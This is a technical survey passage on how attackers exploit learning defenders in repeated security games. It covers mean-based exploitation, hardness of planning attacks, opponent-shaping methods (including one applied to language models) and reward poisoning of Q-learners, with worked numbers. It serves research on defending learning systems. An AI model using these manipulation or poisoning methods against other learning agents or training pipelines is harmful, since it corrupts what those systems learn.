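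The two sides may also value the same assets differently. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who mainly wants to damage infrastructure while the defender mainly wants to prevent civilian casualties.

If the defender always loses λ times what the attacker gains, the game is zero-sum except for its units, as *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows. The regret cap on the attacker's surplus then still holds, with the learner's regret divided by λ. In *GUARD* (2025), a collection of benchmark games, an elephant is worth $2,350 to the attacker and $22,966 to the defender, and the ratio is the same for every elephant. Patrol costs, which *GUARD* puts at $1.17 per kilometre, break this proportion, as do targets with different ratios.

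The cap does not hold without a constant ratio, because the attacker's gain no longer matches the learner's loss. The attacker's gain above the Stackelberg value can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds T, even if the learner has almost no regret.

### Selling to a buyer who learns

The first results of this kind came from auctions. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) asked how much a seller can earn from a buyer who bids using a no-regret rule. The seller is the attacker here because it sets the terms of each round and knows how the buyer learns.

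In their worked example, the buyer's value for the item varies randomly between rounds. It is 1/4 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The best fixed price earns the seller 1/4 per round on average. Against the learning buyer, the seller instead lets the buyer either bid 0 and get nothing or bid 1 and get the item at that round's price. The price is 0 in the first half of the game and 1 in the second.

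The buyer is mean-based and keeps separate totals for each of its three possible values, so it nearly always picks the option that has paid more so far at its current value. At a value of 1, buying never loses money. At a value of 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 from each purchase in the first half and loses 1/2 from each one in the second, so its total from buying stays positive until the end. At a value of 1/4, the losses cancel the early gains after two thirds of the rounds. The seller therefore earns 1 per round from T/2 to 2T/3, and 1/2 per round on average after that. Its total is T/3, compared with T/4 from the best fixed price.

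With more options, timed so that the buyer's early gains run out just as the game ends, the seller can collect almost the buyer's entire value of T/2. The seller can fix this schedule before the first round, and it works for any distribution of values. The lure works only if the buyer considers bids above its own value. If the buyer rules those out, the most the seller can earn in this example is 7T/24, which is still more than T/4.

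### What the attacker can secure

Deng and colleagues extend this work to any two-player game. They prove that the attacker can earn an average payoff arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value V against every no-regret learner. The theorem assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mix of the others always matches or beats.

The attacker can earn this much by repeating its Stackelberg strategy with a small adjustment that makes the intended response strictly better for the learner than any other. Each round in which the learner responds differently then adds to its regret, so a no-regret learner's share of such rounds must shrink toward zero over time.

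In the version of the two-server game where the attacker sells access to the web server for 2 units and to the database for 1, V is 1.5 and the attacker hits the database 25% of the time. If the attacker raises that to 30%, leaving the database open costs the company 0.9 units a day on average, and leaving the web server open costs 0.7. Each day the company guards the web server therefore adds 0.2 units to its expected regret, so a learner with a total regret of 100 can do this on at most 500 days. On the other days the company guards the database, and the attacker earns 1.4 units on average.

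An attacker who doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to find the right strategy by experiment. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, construct games where this takes a number of rounds exponential in the number of attacker actions against one mean-based learner, but only polynomial against any no-swap-regret learner. The mean-based learner responds to its whole history, so the attacker has to play each new strategy for longer than the last before learning anything from the response. A fully informed attacker exploits this long memory, but it delays an attacker who doesn't know the payoffs.

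The guarantee can also fail when the attacker faces more than one learner. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) describes two learners who each earn 1 by coordinating on either of two outcomes. The attacker earns 1 from one outcome and nothing from the other. The learners can settle on the outcome that gives the attacker nothing and have no regret, although the attacker's Stackelberg value is 1 when ties are broken in its favor. In a second example, the attacker averages −1/3 per round, although its Stackelberg value is 0 even when ties are broken against it.

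### When the attacker can't get more

Deng and colleagues also prove that an attacker facing a learner with no swap regret can earn at most V per round on average in the long run. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action and, for each action b, averages the attacker's play over the rounds in which the learner played b. If b were clearly worse than some other action against this average mix, the learner would have earned more by switching to that action in those rounds, and so would have swap regret. Therefore b must be close to a best response. V is by definition the most the attacker can earn from any mix to which the learner best responds, so the attacker averages at most about V in each group of rounds, and therefore overall.

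The attacker's average payoff can stay above its Stackelberg value, V, for a long time. Hartline shows that a learner with average swap regret r limits this payoff to V + Cr, where the constant C depends on the game and can be arbitrarily large. In his example, the attacker earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and the learner earns a small amount ε if it answers Up with Right. All other payoffs are 0. V is 0 because a learner that best-responds answers any use of Up with Right. But C is 1/ε, so at ε = 0.01, the attacker can still earn up to 0.5 per round against a learner with an average swap regret of 0.005. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the learner cares little about something the attacker values highly.

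A learner with only two actions doesn't need a special rule, because low ordinary regret guarantees low swap regret. Replacing every b₁ with b₂ amounts to always playing b₂, and replacing every b₂ with b₁ amounts to always playing b₁. Ordinary regret covers both comparisons. The only other swap exchanges the two actions, and its gain is the sum of the gains from those two replacements. In the two-server game, a no-regret defender therefore limits the attacker to the Stackelberg value in the long run, whatever the servers are worth to each side.

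### A game in which the attacker gets more

When the learner has three actions, the attacker can earn more than the Stackelberg value against any mean-based learner. Deng and colleagues prove this with the following game. Each cell gives the attacker's payoff and then the learner's, and ε is a small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

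The attacker wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but the learner's best response to Bottom is Mid. If the attacker commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner chooses Mid and the attacker gets −2. If the attacker plays Bottom with probability p ≤ 1/2, it gets 0 when the learner chooses Left and 4p − 2 ≤ 0 when the learner chooses Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

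The attacker now plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second half. The table shows this plan over 10,000 rounds with ε = 0.01, against a learner that starts with Left and then always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far.

| Rounds | Attacker | Learner | Attacker earns | Learner earns | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, −5,000, 0 |
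| 5,001 to 5,050 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 | 0, −4,950, 0 |
| 5,051 to 10,000 | Bottom | Right | 9,900 | 0 | −4,950, 0, 0 |

The attacker earns nothing in the first half but leaves Mid 5,000 units behind Right. Mid is the better action in every round of the second half, but it takes all 5,000 rounds to catch up. The attacker averages 0.99 per round.

The same plan works against every mean-based learner if the game is long enough. Deng and colleagues set ε to √γ, where γ is the threshold in the definition of a mean-based learner. This makes Left attractive enough for the learner to settle on it early in the first half, but not so attractive that the learner keeps playing it for long after the switch. The attacker's average payoff per round approaches 1 as T grows.

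The gain is smaller over a shorter game. At ε = 0.01, a multiplicative-weights learner with full feedback and a step size of 0.01 is slow to tell Left from Right. It plays Right in about 2,200 of the 5,000 rounds of Top, and each of these rounds reduces the attacker's payoff by 2 units. The attacker still earns about 5,100 units over the 10,000 rounds.

### Why ordinary regret misses the attack

The learner in the table earns 50 − 50 + 0 = 0. It would have earned −4,950 by always playing Left and 0 by always playing either Mid or Right, so its regret is zero. The multiplicative-weights learner's expected regret is about 41 units, or 0.004 per round.

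The swap regret comes from the 4,950 rounds in which the learner played Right. The attacker played Bottom in all of them, so Mid would have earned 1 each time. Replacing Right with Mid would have gained 4,950 units, or nearly T/2. No other action would have done better in the rounds where the learner played Left, so the total swap regret is 4,950.

Ordinary regret judges Mid over the whole game, and its losses against Top cancel its gains against Bottom. Swap regret compares Mid with Right only in the rounds where the learner chose Right. As Hartline explains, a learner that keeps swap regret low effectively starts a fresh record when it switches to Right, so it soon notices that Mid is better. (A later section covers rules that do this.)

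Brown and colleagues show how to calculate an upper bound on the attacker's long-run average payoff against any no-regret learner. A linear program finds the mix of action pairs that gives the attacker the highest average payoff, provided that no single fixed action would have given the learner a higher average payoff. For the game above, the bound approaches 1 as ε goes to zero, so playing Top and then Bottom is close to the best attack on any no-regret learner. If the program instead requires zero swap regret, the bound drops to the Stackelberg value, which is 0.

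An assessor who knows both sides' payoffs can compute both ceilings, and the difference is the most that a guarantee of low swap regret could be worth in the long run. This difference may overstate the risk of using a mean-based learner, because the higher ceiling can depend on the learner playing dominated actions, which a mean-based learner hardly ever does. Brown and colleagues give a game in which the two ceilings differ but no attacker can beat the Stackelberg value in the long run against a mean-based learner.

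### The attacker's gain and the learner's loss

In the game with Top and Bottom, the attacker gains nearly 1 unit per round, but the learner is hardly worse off. It earns about 0, as it would have if the attacker had mixed Top and Bottom equally in every round and the learner had answered with Right. The learner also couldn't simply have collected the 4,950 units of swap regret, because if it had answered Bottom with Mid, the attacker would have lost 2 units per round and had a strong reason to stop playing Bottom.

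In *Mean-Based Algorithms*, Durmann and Kleber (2026) show that the regret of a mean-based learner in this game grows more slowly than T. They conclude that such learners are "predictable" but not necessarily "exploitable". Being predictable may even help a learner, much as committing first helps a Stackelberg leader, and they cite research on repeated games in which both sides benefit. But they also construct some mean-based learners whose regret grows in proportion to T.

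They are right about this game, but a defender can't rely on low regret as evidence that an attack did little harm. Regret only compares the learner's own actions with one another, so it leaves out damage that occurs whichever action the learner takes. Suppose the learner also loses 5 units in each round of Bottom, for instance from cleaning up after an intrusion. All three of the learner's totals fall by the same amount, so its choices, its regret and the Stackelberg value don't change. But the learner now loses 25,000 units to the attack over 10,000 rounds.

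The attacker's gain also affects whether it attacks. An attacker that can earn 0 by staying away has no reason to attack a learner that limits it to the Stackelberg value of 0, but it does have a reason to attack one that lets it earn 1 per round. In the example with clean-up costs, a defender could lose 25,000 units because its update rule made the attack profitable, and its regret would still be close to zero.

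The auction shows that a learner can also lose directly. When the seller extracts the buyer's full value, the buyer gets almost nothing, whereas a fixed price of 1/4, which earns the seller as much as any other fixed price, would have left the buyer 1/4 per round. The buyer still has almost no regret, because no fixed way of bidding would have done noticeably better against the seller's schedule. A defender should therefore estimate its total loss under attack and compare it with its loss under other update rules, allowing for the attacker to adapt its plan to each rule.

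### The deception bonus in random games

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* introduces the deception bonus, a measure of how much an attacker can gain from manipulation. It is the total payoff over T rounds from the attacker's best sequence of actions, minus T times the Stackelberg value. The bonus depends on both the game and the learner. It is zero if the learner has one action that is strictly best whatever the attacker does, but in other cases it can grow in proportion to T.

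In one example, the learner in matching pennies has a third option of sitting out, which earns it a tiny reward and the attacker nothing. The learner follows the leader, always playing the action with the highest total reward so far. An attacker who alternates between heads and tails makes this learner alternate between guessing wrong and sitting out. The attacker therefore earns 1 point every second round, although the game's Stackelberg value is 0.

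The researchers then measured the bonus against follow-the-leader in random games, with payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and 500 trials per setting. In games of 25 rounds, the average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in general-sum ones. As the number of actions increased, the bonus rose in zero-sum games but stayed roughly flat in general-sum ones. With three actions per player, it grew roughly in line with the number of rounds in both kinds of game. The researchers suggest that random general-sum games often contain outcomes good for both players, which leaves less to gain from deception.

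Follow-the-leader is not a no-regret rule, so the large bonus an attacker can earn against it in zero-sum games doesn't extend to no-regret learners, whose regret cap limits the bonus. In some general-sum games, such as the one with Top and Bottom, an attacker can still earn a lasting bonus per round against no-regret learners.

The small bonus in general-sum games is more relevant to defenders, but real security games are not drawn at random. The two sides' interests mostly conflict, so fewer outcomes suit both. Individual games can also have a large bonus even when the average is low. Finding the exact bonus for a particular game can be very hard, but Brown and colleagues' upper bound can be computed with just a linear program and applies to every no-regret learner.

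## Finding an attack when exact planning is too costly

When exact planning takes too long, the simplest shortcut is a greedy attack. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* describes a game in which a greedy attack performs very poorly. The table renames the game's actions. Each cell shows the attacker's payoff and then the learner's. B is large and δ is tiny.

| | Block | Allow |
|---|---|---|
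| Harmless traffic | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Attack | 1, 1 + δ | B, 0 |

The learner uses follow-the-leader, which always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, and it starts with Block. Attacking earns more than harmless traffic whatever the learner does, so a greedy attacker attacks in every round. Block then keeps the highest total payoff, so the learner keeps blocking and the attacker earns 1 per round.

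Suppose the attacker alternates, starting with harmless traffic. After the first round, Allow has a total of 1 and Block has 0, so the learner allows traffic in round 2 and the attacker earns B. The attack puts Block ahead by δ, and the next harmless round puts Allow ahead again. The attacker averages B/2 per round, which is 50 times what the greedy attacker earns when B = 100.

The attacker can also earn almost B/2 without precise timing, by sending harmless traffic at random slightly more than half the time. In the long run, the learner will then nearly always allow traffic. B/2 is the game's Stackelberg value, so greedy play can earn far less than even a fixed strategy would.

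Other profitable plans are much harder to find by chance. The same paper constructs a game with five attacker actions and seven learner actions in which only one combination gives the attacker any payoff. The learner plays its action in that combination only when the totals of its other six actions are all exactly zero. With payoffs based on the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, the attacker needs 12,900 rounds of preparation, with no payoff, to reach that state. An attacker who repeats a short sequence, or plans only a few hundred rounds ahead, gets nothing. The construction depends on exact whole-number payoffs, so it is more a warning about general planning methods than a likely attack.

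### Hardness results for general-sum games

Since 2024, several papers have proved that planning against a learner is NP-hard when the number of actions can grow along with the number of rounds, T. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding one would prove that P = NP and give efficient algorithms for thousands of other problems, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

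Assos and colleagues proved the first of these results in 2024, for fictitious play, also called following the leader. They built games in which finding the best attack means finding a route that visits every city on a map exactly once and returns to the start. It is hard to tell whether the best attack in these games earns T units or at most T − 1. An attacker who can't solve the problem might therefore fall only one unit short of the best attack over the whole game.

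In 2025, Assos and colleagues proved a stronger result for multiplicative weights, in which the attacker's shortfall grows in proportion to T. Their games encode a version of the travelling salesman problem where every road is worth 1 or 2 and the goal is the most valuable round trip. Each attacker action is a road, and the attacker does best by using each road on its trip for a fixed number of rounds, k, before moving to the next. The learner has two alarm actions for each city. If the attacker enters or leaves a city for noticeably more than k rounds in total, an alarm action has the highest of the learner's totals, and the attacker earns almost nothing for the rest of the game. A good attack therefore passes through each city about once, and the best attack follows the most valuable round trip.

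The result holds even for very slow learners, with step sizes as small as 1/T^0.99. But the shortfall it guarantees is small. The main step of the proof, in which the learner starts with unequal totals, rules out only methods that always earn more than 1069/1070 of the best total, so it does not rule out a method that always earns 99.9%.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result in October 2026, in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*. Their proof covers mean-based learners that react to small enough differences between their totals, including FTRL with the squared penalty at suitable step sizes. The problem stays hard even when the attacker can mix its actions in every round, although mixing makes the Stackelberg value easy to compute.

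Their games encode the independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. For each vertex, the attacker has an activation action and a harvesting action, and the learner has a rewarding action, the only one against which harvesting that vertex pays. The learner also has an alarm action for each edge. With k = 100, an attack runs as follows:

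1. The attacker plays a setup action until every rewarding action has a total of −100 and every alarm has a total of −150.
2. It activates a vertex for 150 rounds, which raises that vertex's rewarding action to 50 and the alarms on its edges to 0.
3. It harvests the vertex for 50 rounds. The learner mostly plays the rewarding action, so the attacker earns close to 1 per round, but each round lowers that action's total by 1.
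4. It moves on to another vertex.

If the next vertex shares an edge with the first, activating it raises the alarm on that edge to 150. The new rewarding action reaches only 50, so the learner plays the alarm and the attacker earns nothing. The attacker can lower the alarm by returning to the setup action, but this also lowers all the rewarding actions. The attacker's total therefore depends on how many vertices it can find with no edges between them. Mixing actions within a round doesn't help, because the learner's totals depend only on how much the attacker has used each action, including fractions of a round.

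This proof sets a much stricter limit on attackers than the 2025 proof does. Its bounds imply that no efficient method can always achieve even 30% of the best possible total in these games.

Overman (2026), in *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games*, studied planning in rank-one games, which are nearly zero-sum. The two payoffs in each cell add up to u(i)v(j), one number for the attacker's action times another for the learner's, instead of 0. An efficient algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium of such a game, but Overman proves that finding the attacker's best total against continuous-time multiplicative weights is NP-hard, even to within 0.1 units. The proof encodes the problem of finding the largest group of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another.

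The problem remains hard even if the attacker has to use the same mix throughout, so timing isn't the only source of difficulty. This result matters less in practice than the previous two, because the error of 0.1 units applies to the whole game, however long it lasts.

A best attack is easy to find in rank-one games with two actions per player, because some best attack switches actions at most once. Overman illustrates this with a simpler version of the traffic game, in which the attacker earns 1 for attacking while the learner allows traffic, the learner earns 1 for allowing harmless traffic, and all other payoffs are 0. If the learner is very slow, with η = 4/T, no fixed mix of actions earns the attacker more than 0.5T, but sending harmless traffic for the first 20% of the time and then attacking earns about 0.55T.

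### Why zero-sum games are easier

In a zero-sum game against a no-regret learner, the greedy attack is close to optimal. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* gives a short proof. For any mix the learner plays, some attacker action earns at least the game value V, so a greedy attacker who knows the current mix earns at least T × V over T rounds. By the regret cap, no attack can earn more than T × V plus the learner's regret, so the greedy attack falls short of the best one by at most that regret.

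Planning can still affect the surplus above the game value, but simple methods are enough to collect it. The same paper shows that a fixed list of single actions can replace the mixed strategies from earlier work. To profit while the learner abandons bad actions, the attacker only has to play each action about as often as its max-min strategy prescribes, in any order. This reduces the gain guaranteed by mixing by at most one unit for each action the attacker uses. To profit from the learner's delayed reactions, the attacker has to keep each action's count within one play of its target throughout the game.

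Against a learner that follows the leader, planning is NP-hard even in zero-sum games. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* proves that no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best total unless P = NP. The argument for greedy play fails here because this learner's regret can grow linearly with T. A greedy attacker still secures the game value, but the best attack may earn far more.

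A learner can lose more than a no-regret learner even when the best attack against it is harder to find. An attacker may cause much of that loss without finding the best attack.

### How much protection hardness gives a defender

A defender can't rely on these theorems for protection. Cryptography needs problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key, but the hardness results for learners show only that some games are hard. The proofs use specially designed games, with alarm actions that punish every shortcut. A company faces one particular game, often with few actions, and the theorems give no reason to think that game is one of the hard ones.

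The hard games also depend on exact payoffs. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open how much the payoffs can vary randomly before their result fails, and whether efficient planning becomes possible beyond that point. It is also unknown whether planning against a follow-the-leader learner stays hard in zero-sum games whose payoffs are modest whole numbers.

Researchers have found efficient attacks in several settings with more structure. Assos and colleagues list repeated auctions, contracts and persuasion, where a planner can get close to the best possible result against a standard learner. In the game with Top and Bottom from the previous section, the attacker can earn nearly the maximum by switching once, halfway through. An attacker also needs only one profitable plan for the defender it faces, not an algorithm that works for every game, and finding that plan may be worth a few days of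 computation.

### Exact plans for small games and short memories

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* gives several ways to plan against learners that respond only to how many times the attacker has taken each action, such as multiplicative weights with full feedback. A Q-learner also responds to the order of those actions, so attackers can use value iteration against it instead.

The exact method fills in a table with one entry for each possible combination of counts. An entry such as (3, 2) holds the most the attacker can earn in five rounds by playing its first action three times and its second twice. The attacker can reach (3, 2) either from (2, 2) by playing its first action or from (3, 1) by playing its second. For each case, the method adds what the final action would earn against the learner's response at that point to the earlier entry, and it keeps the larger sum.

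If the learner looks only at the attacker's last m actions, the table has to record those actions in order, since the oldest one drops out each round. The table below omits constant factors and uses a and b for the numbers of attacker and learner actions. The last two methods assume that the attacker's payoffs are never negative, and H is the largest payoff.

| Learner's memory | What the attacker earns | Running time | Steps when a = b = 3 |
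|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | The best total | a² b T^a | 27 billion for T = 1,000 |
| Last m actions | The best total | a^(m+2) b T | 6.6 million for m = 5, T = 1,000 |
| Last m actions | At least half of the best total | b a³ (m + 2a)^(2a) | 180 billion for m = 30, any T |
| Last m actions | The best total minus (3a^m + m)H | a^(2m+1) + a^m (m + ab) | 180,000 for m = 5, any long T |

An ordinary computer can carry out a few billion simple steps in seconds or minutes, so all four examples are feasible for an attacker. The first method becomes impractical as the number of attacker actions grows, and the second as the memory grows. At m = 30, the exact method would need more than 10^18 steps.

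The third method divides the game into blocks as long as the learner's memory. The attacker uses every other block only to prepare the learner and collects its profit in the blocks between. Either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks must account for at least half of the best possible total profit, so the attacker collects in whichever set yields more.

The fourth method finds the sequence of attacks with the highest average payoff when repeated forever. At m = 5, its total falls short of the optimum by at most 734 times the largest single-round payoff. That could be most of the total over 1,000 rounds, but over a million rounds it is less than 0.1% of what the attacker would get by earning the largest payoff every round. An attacker can therefore exploit a learner with a short memory by calculating a simple loop of attacks once and repeating it.

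An attacker can also plan when it knows only that the learner uses one of several candidate update rules, each with a memory of m actions. It can prepare a plan for each rule and treat the choice between plans as a bandit problem, trying them out and gradually favouring those with higher payoffs. Over T rounds, this earns at least half of the best total payoff, minus a loss that grows with √(number of candidates × mT). With payoffs between 0 and 1, ten candidates, m = 5 and a million rounds, the square root is about 7,000 units of payoff. The guarantee requires a neutral action that gives both sides a payoff of zero, so that the attacker can clear the learner's memory between trials.

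An attacker who doesn't know the learner's payoffs can settle for a strategy that is better than similar ones. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe a 2025 method by Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang in which the attacker finds such a strategy by making small changes to its past play and observing the learner's response. Under some conditions on the game, the effort required grows only polynomially with the number of actions, but exponentially with the precision the attacker wants.

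### Attackers trained to shape a learner

If the defender is a neural network, its learner state consists of thousands or billions of parameters, which have too many possible values to list in a table. Opponent shaping replaces exact planning with training. The attacker is also a learning program, rewarded for how its moves affect the other player's updates. Much of this research aims to get selfish learners to cooperate, but the same methods can exploit them.

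Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. Many learners improve by gradient steps. They calculate how their payoff would change with each parameter and move the parameters a little in the direction that raises it. Ordinary gradient learners treat the other player as fixed, but a LOLA player calculates the other player's next gradient step and improves its own payoff as it would be after that step.

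The game with a database worth 3 units and a web server worth 1 shows the difference. Suppose the defender guards each server half the time, and the attacker hits the database with probability x. The defender's payoff improves at a rate of 4x − 1 as it guards the database more, so with a step size of 0.1 its new probability of guarding the database is 0.5 + 0.1(4x − 1). An ordinary attacker sees only that the database pays more against an even split, and moves x towards 1. But at x = 1 the defender moves to guarding the database 80% of the time, and the attacker's expected payoff drops to 0.6. An attacker who takes the defender's step into account can expect

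1.8x − 1.6x² + 0.4

in the next round if it keeps x the same. This is highest at x = 0.5625, where the attacker earns 0.91.

A LOLA attacker has to know or estimate the learner's parameters, payoffs and update rule for this calculation, and it looks only a short way ahead. Lu and colleagues addressed both limits in 2022 with M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping). As Lee and colleagues describe it, M-FOS treats the learner's whole period of learning as one long game, in which each move is the attacker's choice of its next policy. The attacker plays this game many times and learns by trial and error which sequences of policies earn high rewards. It doesn't need the learner's update formula, but in games with a payoff matrix the standard version observes the learner's current policy. A later method, SHAPER, uses its own history of play instead.

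Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025, makes shaping easier to add to large neural networks. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the player's average behaviour in the same situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which adds a term to the shaper's own advantage. This term is the sum of the shaper's discounted past advantages, multiplied by the other player's current advantage. If the shaper has been doing well, it favours actions that help the other player, and if it has been doing badly, it favours actions that hurt the other player. The other player can then learn that it does better when it treats the shaper well.

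The formula fits into PPO and can handle more than two players, continuous actions and players who see only part of what is happening. The shaper has to estimate the other player's advantages, which requires some knowledge of what that player wants. Lee and colleagues left the method out of a comparison because their version failed their reproduction tests.

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted model-free shaping to language models by presenting the game in structured text prompts, a method they call ShapeLLM. The attacking model has no access to the other model's parameters and influences it only through play. In cooperative games, it steered play towards outcomes that benefited both models.

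Lee and colleagues' attacker, DUOS, learns an update rule instead of a policy. After each match, a neural network takes the attacker's own payoffs and both players' moves as input and outputs a change to the attacker's policy. During training, the researchers added random variations to these changes and reinforced the ones that led to higher payoffs over 100 matches. The practice opponents were copies of DUOS (40%), ordinary gradient learners (40%), and players that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected (10% each). After training, the rule stays fixed, and the attacker needs no information about the other player's parameters, payoffs or update rule.

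Lee and colleagues then entered DUOS in a tournament with earlier methods. The table shows some of the results, scaled so that the best entrant in each game scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The scores are averages over all opponents, including other shapers.

| Method | What it uses during play | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Own payoffs and observed play | 1.00 | 0.84 |
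| SHAPER | Own history | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| M-FOS, history version | Own policy and the moves of the last match | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| M-FOS | Opponent's policy | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| LOLA with an estimated opponent | Observed moves and both players' payoffs | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary gradient learner | Opponent's policy | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Matching pennies is the closest of these games to a security problem. The ordinary learner came last in it despite having access to its opponent's policy, while the three best methods had no such access. The methods differ in too many other ways for this result to measure the value of that information, but it shows that a shaper can do well without access to the learner's policy. DUOS also handled some uncertainty about the learner's settings, since the ordinary learner in the tournament updated faster than any DUOS had trained against.

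The coin-collecting game, with its PPO learner, is a harder test. DUOS failed to steer the learner in this game and scored 0.68. Two older methods, SHAPER and M-FOS, scored 1.00 and 0.84, while the PPO learner scored 0.30. These scores alone don't prove that the older methods outscored the PPO learner by steering their opponents' updates.

Shapers have weaknesses too. SHAPER and M-FOS, which trained only against ordinary learners, kept driving straight in Chicken, where two players drive at each other and the first to swerve loses. DUOS didn't swerve either, so its games against them mostly ended in crashes, with zero payoff for both sides. A shaper is also a learner that others can exploit. Lee and colleagues trained opponents specifically to beat DUOS in matching pennies. Training DUOS further against those opponents cut its exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144.

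The largest practical obstacle for an attacker is the amount of practice it needs. A version of DUOS that trained only against copies of itself needed 256,000 simulated lifetimes of the prisoner's dilemma, and a comparable version of M-FOS used about 2.8 million. No attacker could practise that often against a company's live defender, so the attacker would need a copy or a good simulation of the defender that it can restart at will. The attack would then have to work against the real defender.

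## Attacks that falsify what the defender learns from

The attackers in the previous sections made only legal moves, and the defender saw the results correctly. Some attackers can also falsify the results, which researchers call poisoning. An intruder who controls a monitoring tool could delete an alert to make it look as if no break-in happened, or report false losses whenever the defender guards a certain server. If the defender tries to infer the attacker's goals, an attacker without this access can still mislead it by acting like someone with different goals.

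*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists the reward, the learner's action before it takes effect, and the way the environment responds as things an attacker can alter. An attacker can also alter what the learner observes. Suppose an intruder takes over the web server and hides this from the learner. A Q-learner with separate estimates for each condition of the network will then choose its action as if the network were intact. It will also record the result under the wrong condition, so its estimates for an intact network get worse and its estimates for a compromised one don't improve.

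### A model of reward poisoning

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who sits between a Q-learner and its environment. The learner usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with probability ε it picks one at random. After each action, the attacker sees the true reward and the learner's full table of Q-values, then adds a number δ to the reward before the learner receives it. The absolute value of δ can't exceed a limit Δ.

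The attacker has a target policy, which specifies the actions it wants the learner to prefer in certain situations. It tries to minimise the number of steps in which the Q-table still gives a different action the highest value. This is another planning problem of the kind described earlier, where the state includes the learner's Q-values and the attacker's move is the falsified amount.

The main example is a chain of five positions. The learner moves left or right. Each move gives a reward of -0.1, and reaching the right end adds 1. The attacker wants the learner to keep running into the wall at the left end. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the true value of moving right from the left end is 0.385 and the true value of moving left is 0.247, a gap of about 0.14.

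Adding Δ to every reward raises a long-run estimate by Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Δ/(1 − γ), or 10Δ in this example. Zhang and colleagues prove that no sequence of false rewards can shift an estimate further than this in the long run, if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. To reverse the gap, the attacker has to raise one estimate and lower the other by a total of 0.14, so the attack must fail if Δ is below 0.0069. They also prove that a simple attack succeeds if Δ is above 0.132. The theory doesn't cover values between these limits, but every attack they simulated at Δ = 0.1 worked.

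Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. This helps only if the attacker's limit stays the same when the rewards grow. Rejecting rewards outside the normal range also doesn't help much, because an attacker can do damage within that range. In the chain, an attacker could report a reward of 1 instead of −0.1, which is within the normal range but changes the reward by 160 times the safe limit.

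### Why it helps to follow the learner's state

In a preset attack, the attacker decides in advance how to falsify the reward for each action in each situation. An adaptive attacker also looks at the learner's current Q-values, so it can calculate exactly how much it needs to change the reward.

Suppose a defender with a step size of 0.2 values guarding the database at −0.5 and guarding the web server at −1.5. An attacker who wants the defender to prefer the web server waits until the defender next guards the database, then reports a loss of 6 units. The estimate for the database falls to −0.5 + 0.2 × (−6 + 0.5) = −1.6, and the defender now prefers the web server. The attacker can then stop lying until an honest result is about to reverse the order. A preset attack can't be timed this way because it doesn't respond to the defender's estimates.

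The larger advantage comes from steering the learner to the states the attacker wants it to visit. In the chain, a learner that prefers to move right goes left only when it explores. At ε = 0.1, it goes left on 5% of steps, because 10% of its moves are random and half of those go left. The chance of three left moves in a row is therefore 1 in 8,000, and each additional left move makes the run 20 times less likely. An attacker who only falsifies rewards at the left end may wait a very long time for the learner to get there.

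The adaptive attack first falsifies rewards on the way to the target situation, so that the learner moves towards it. Once the learner arrives, the attack makes the target action look best. If there are several target situations, the attack starts with the one furthest from the learner's starting point, and later steps don't undo earlier ones.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of situations, if Δ is large enough and there are few targets. Each additional target can multiply the bound by the ratio of the number of actions to ε, a ratio of 20 in the chain. For preset attacks, they prove only an exponential upper bound, so their evidence that these attacks are actually that slow comes from simulations. With Δ = 2 and chains of 3 to 12 positions, the time taken by the best preset attack they found grew exponentially with chain length,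 while the time for adaptive attacks grew linearly.

In the five-position chain, the adaptive attack needed 30 steps on average and the preset attack needed 9,430. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of following the learner's state, because the adaptive attack could change each reward by up to 1 and the preset attack by only up to 0.2. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than preset ones, so an attacker who can change each reward only slightly gains little from seeing the Q-values.

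Zhang and colleagues also trained attackers with a standard deep reinforcement-learning method. Attackers trained from scratch never achieved all of their target actions. When training started from the hand-designed attack, the resulting attack took about 500 steps on a 10 × 10 grid, half as many as the hand-designed attack alone.

Adaptive attacks can also be much cruder. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) simulates a wireless network in which an attacker reverses or shrinks the reward whenever the learner's Q-value rises above a threshold, penalising or under-rewarding behaviour that was working.

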